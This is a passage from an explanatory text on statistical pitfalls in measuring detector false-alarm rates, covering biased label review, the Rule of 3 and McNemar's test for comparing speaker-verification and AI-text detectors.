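A tester with 45 apparent false alarms will naturally want to review them. If the review identifies all 15 wrong labels and nothing else, the count returns to the correct 30. But suppose the reviewer, knowing that the detector disagreed with the label, also wrongly accepts the detector's decision in six of the 30 genuine errors. The count then falls to 24 and the measured rate to 0.08%. Because the review covers only apparent false alarms, it cannot add errors to offset the six wrongly removed.

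The review misses errors that the labeller and the detector both made. If both mistook a similar-sounding impostor for the target in ten recordings, those recordings would count as correct acceptances. Correct labels would raise the number of false alarms from 30 to 40. Such shared mistakes are most likely when the labels came from another classifier, or from people who could see a classifier's answer.

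Reviewers are less likely to favour the detector if they recheck a mixture of errors and correct decisions without seeing its answers. But a random sample of correct decisions is a weak check on its own. If reviewers recheck 500 of the 29,955 apparently correct rejections and find nothing wrong, up to about 180 of the 29,955 labels could still be wrong by the Rule of 3. Reviewers will probably find more wrong labels for the same effort by rechecking trials with scores near the threshold and accepted target trials that other evidence makes doubtful.

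The FIDO Alliance deals with the problem by letting laboratories exclude data only for reasons that they fixed in advance and that have nothing to do with the comparison scores. This rule leaves some wrong labels in the count, so it can be unfair to a very accurate product, but a buyer knows which way the remaining bias is likely to go. When a report says that the testers corrected the labels, the reader should look for the error counts before and after the correction, and for evidence that the testers also rechecked decisions originally counted as correct.

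### Whether one system beats another

People often cite error rates to claim that one system is better than another. Suppose two detectors run on the same 30,000 non-target trials, and detector A raises 30 false alarms while detector B raises 20. B's rate is a third lower, but to judge whether the difference is real, the reader also needs to know how many false alarms the two detectors share.

If they share 12, A alone makes 18 errors and B alone makes 8. McNemar's test uses only these 26 errors. If the two detectors were equally good, each error would be equally likely to belong to A or to B, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test asks how often 26 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8:

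*p* = 2 × (C(26, 0) + C(26, 1) + … + C(26, 8)) ÷ 2²⁶ = 0.076

A difference this large would therefore occur in about 8% of tests of equally good detectors. This is some evidence that B is better, but it does not meet the usual 5% standard. A test twice as large with the same proportions, 36 errors against 16, would give a *p* of about 0.008.

The same totals of 30 and 20 can give quite different answers.

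| Errors that both make | Errors of A alone | Errors of B alone | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 18 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 14 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 12 | 2 | 0.01 |

Testing two systems on the same trials therefore helps most when they tend to err on the same ones, which is not always the case. On English web pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that their two detectors both flagged the same 5,278 human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. One detector had learned from labelled examples and the other measured how predictable the text was, which probably explains why they erred on different pages. On AI-written texts, however, they did tend to miss the same ones.

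Sometimes the error totals are enough to compare two detectors, even if the overlap between their errors is unknown. Kharisma cites an independent test in which three detectors were run on the same 1,992 human passages. The false-positive rates were 0.1% for Pangram (1 or 2 errors, allowing for rounding), 0.2% for Originality.ai (3 or 4) and 0.7% for GPTZero (13 or 14). Whatever the overlap, *p* is below 0.01 for Pangram against GPTZero and at least 0.25 for Pangram against Originality.ai. The test supports the claim that Pangram has a lower false-positive rate than GPTZero, but it doesn't establish a difference between Pangram and Originality.ai, even though Originality.ai's reported rate is twice Pangram's.

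The McNemar test treats the unshared errors as independent, so the third of the five questions applies here too. If ten of A's 18 extra false alarms involve the same speaker, the *p*-value greatly overstates the evidence for B. The labels also need to be checked equally for both systems. If a vendor rechecks only its own system's errors and clears six of them, that system can appear to be ahead when it is not.

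Finally, a detector may have fewer false alarms only because its threshold is stricter. Under the bell-curve model, raising the threshold of the detector in the running example by about an eighth of a standard deviation would cut its expected false alarms from 30 to 20 and raise its expected misses from 30 to 41. If B has 20 false alarms and 41 misses, it could be the same detector as A with a higher threshold, so showing that B is better requires both error counts.
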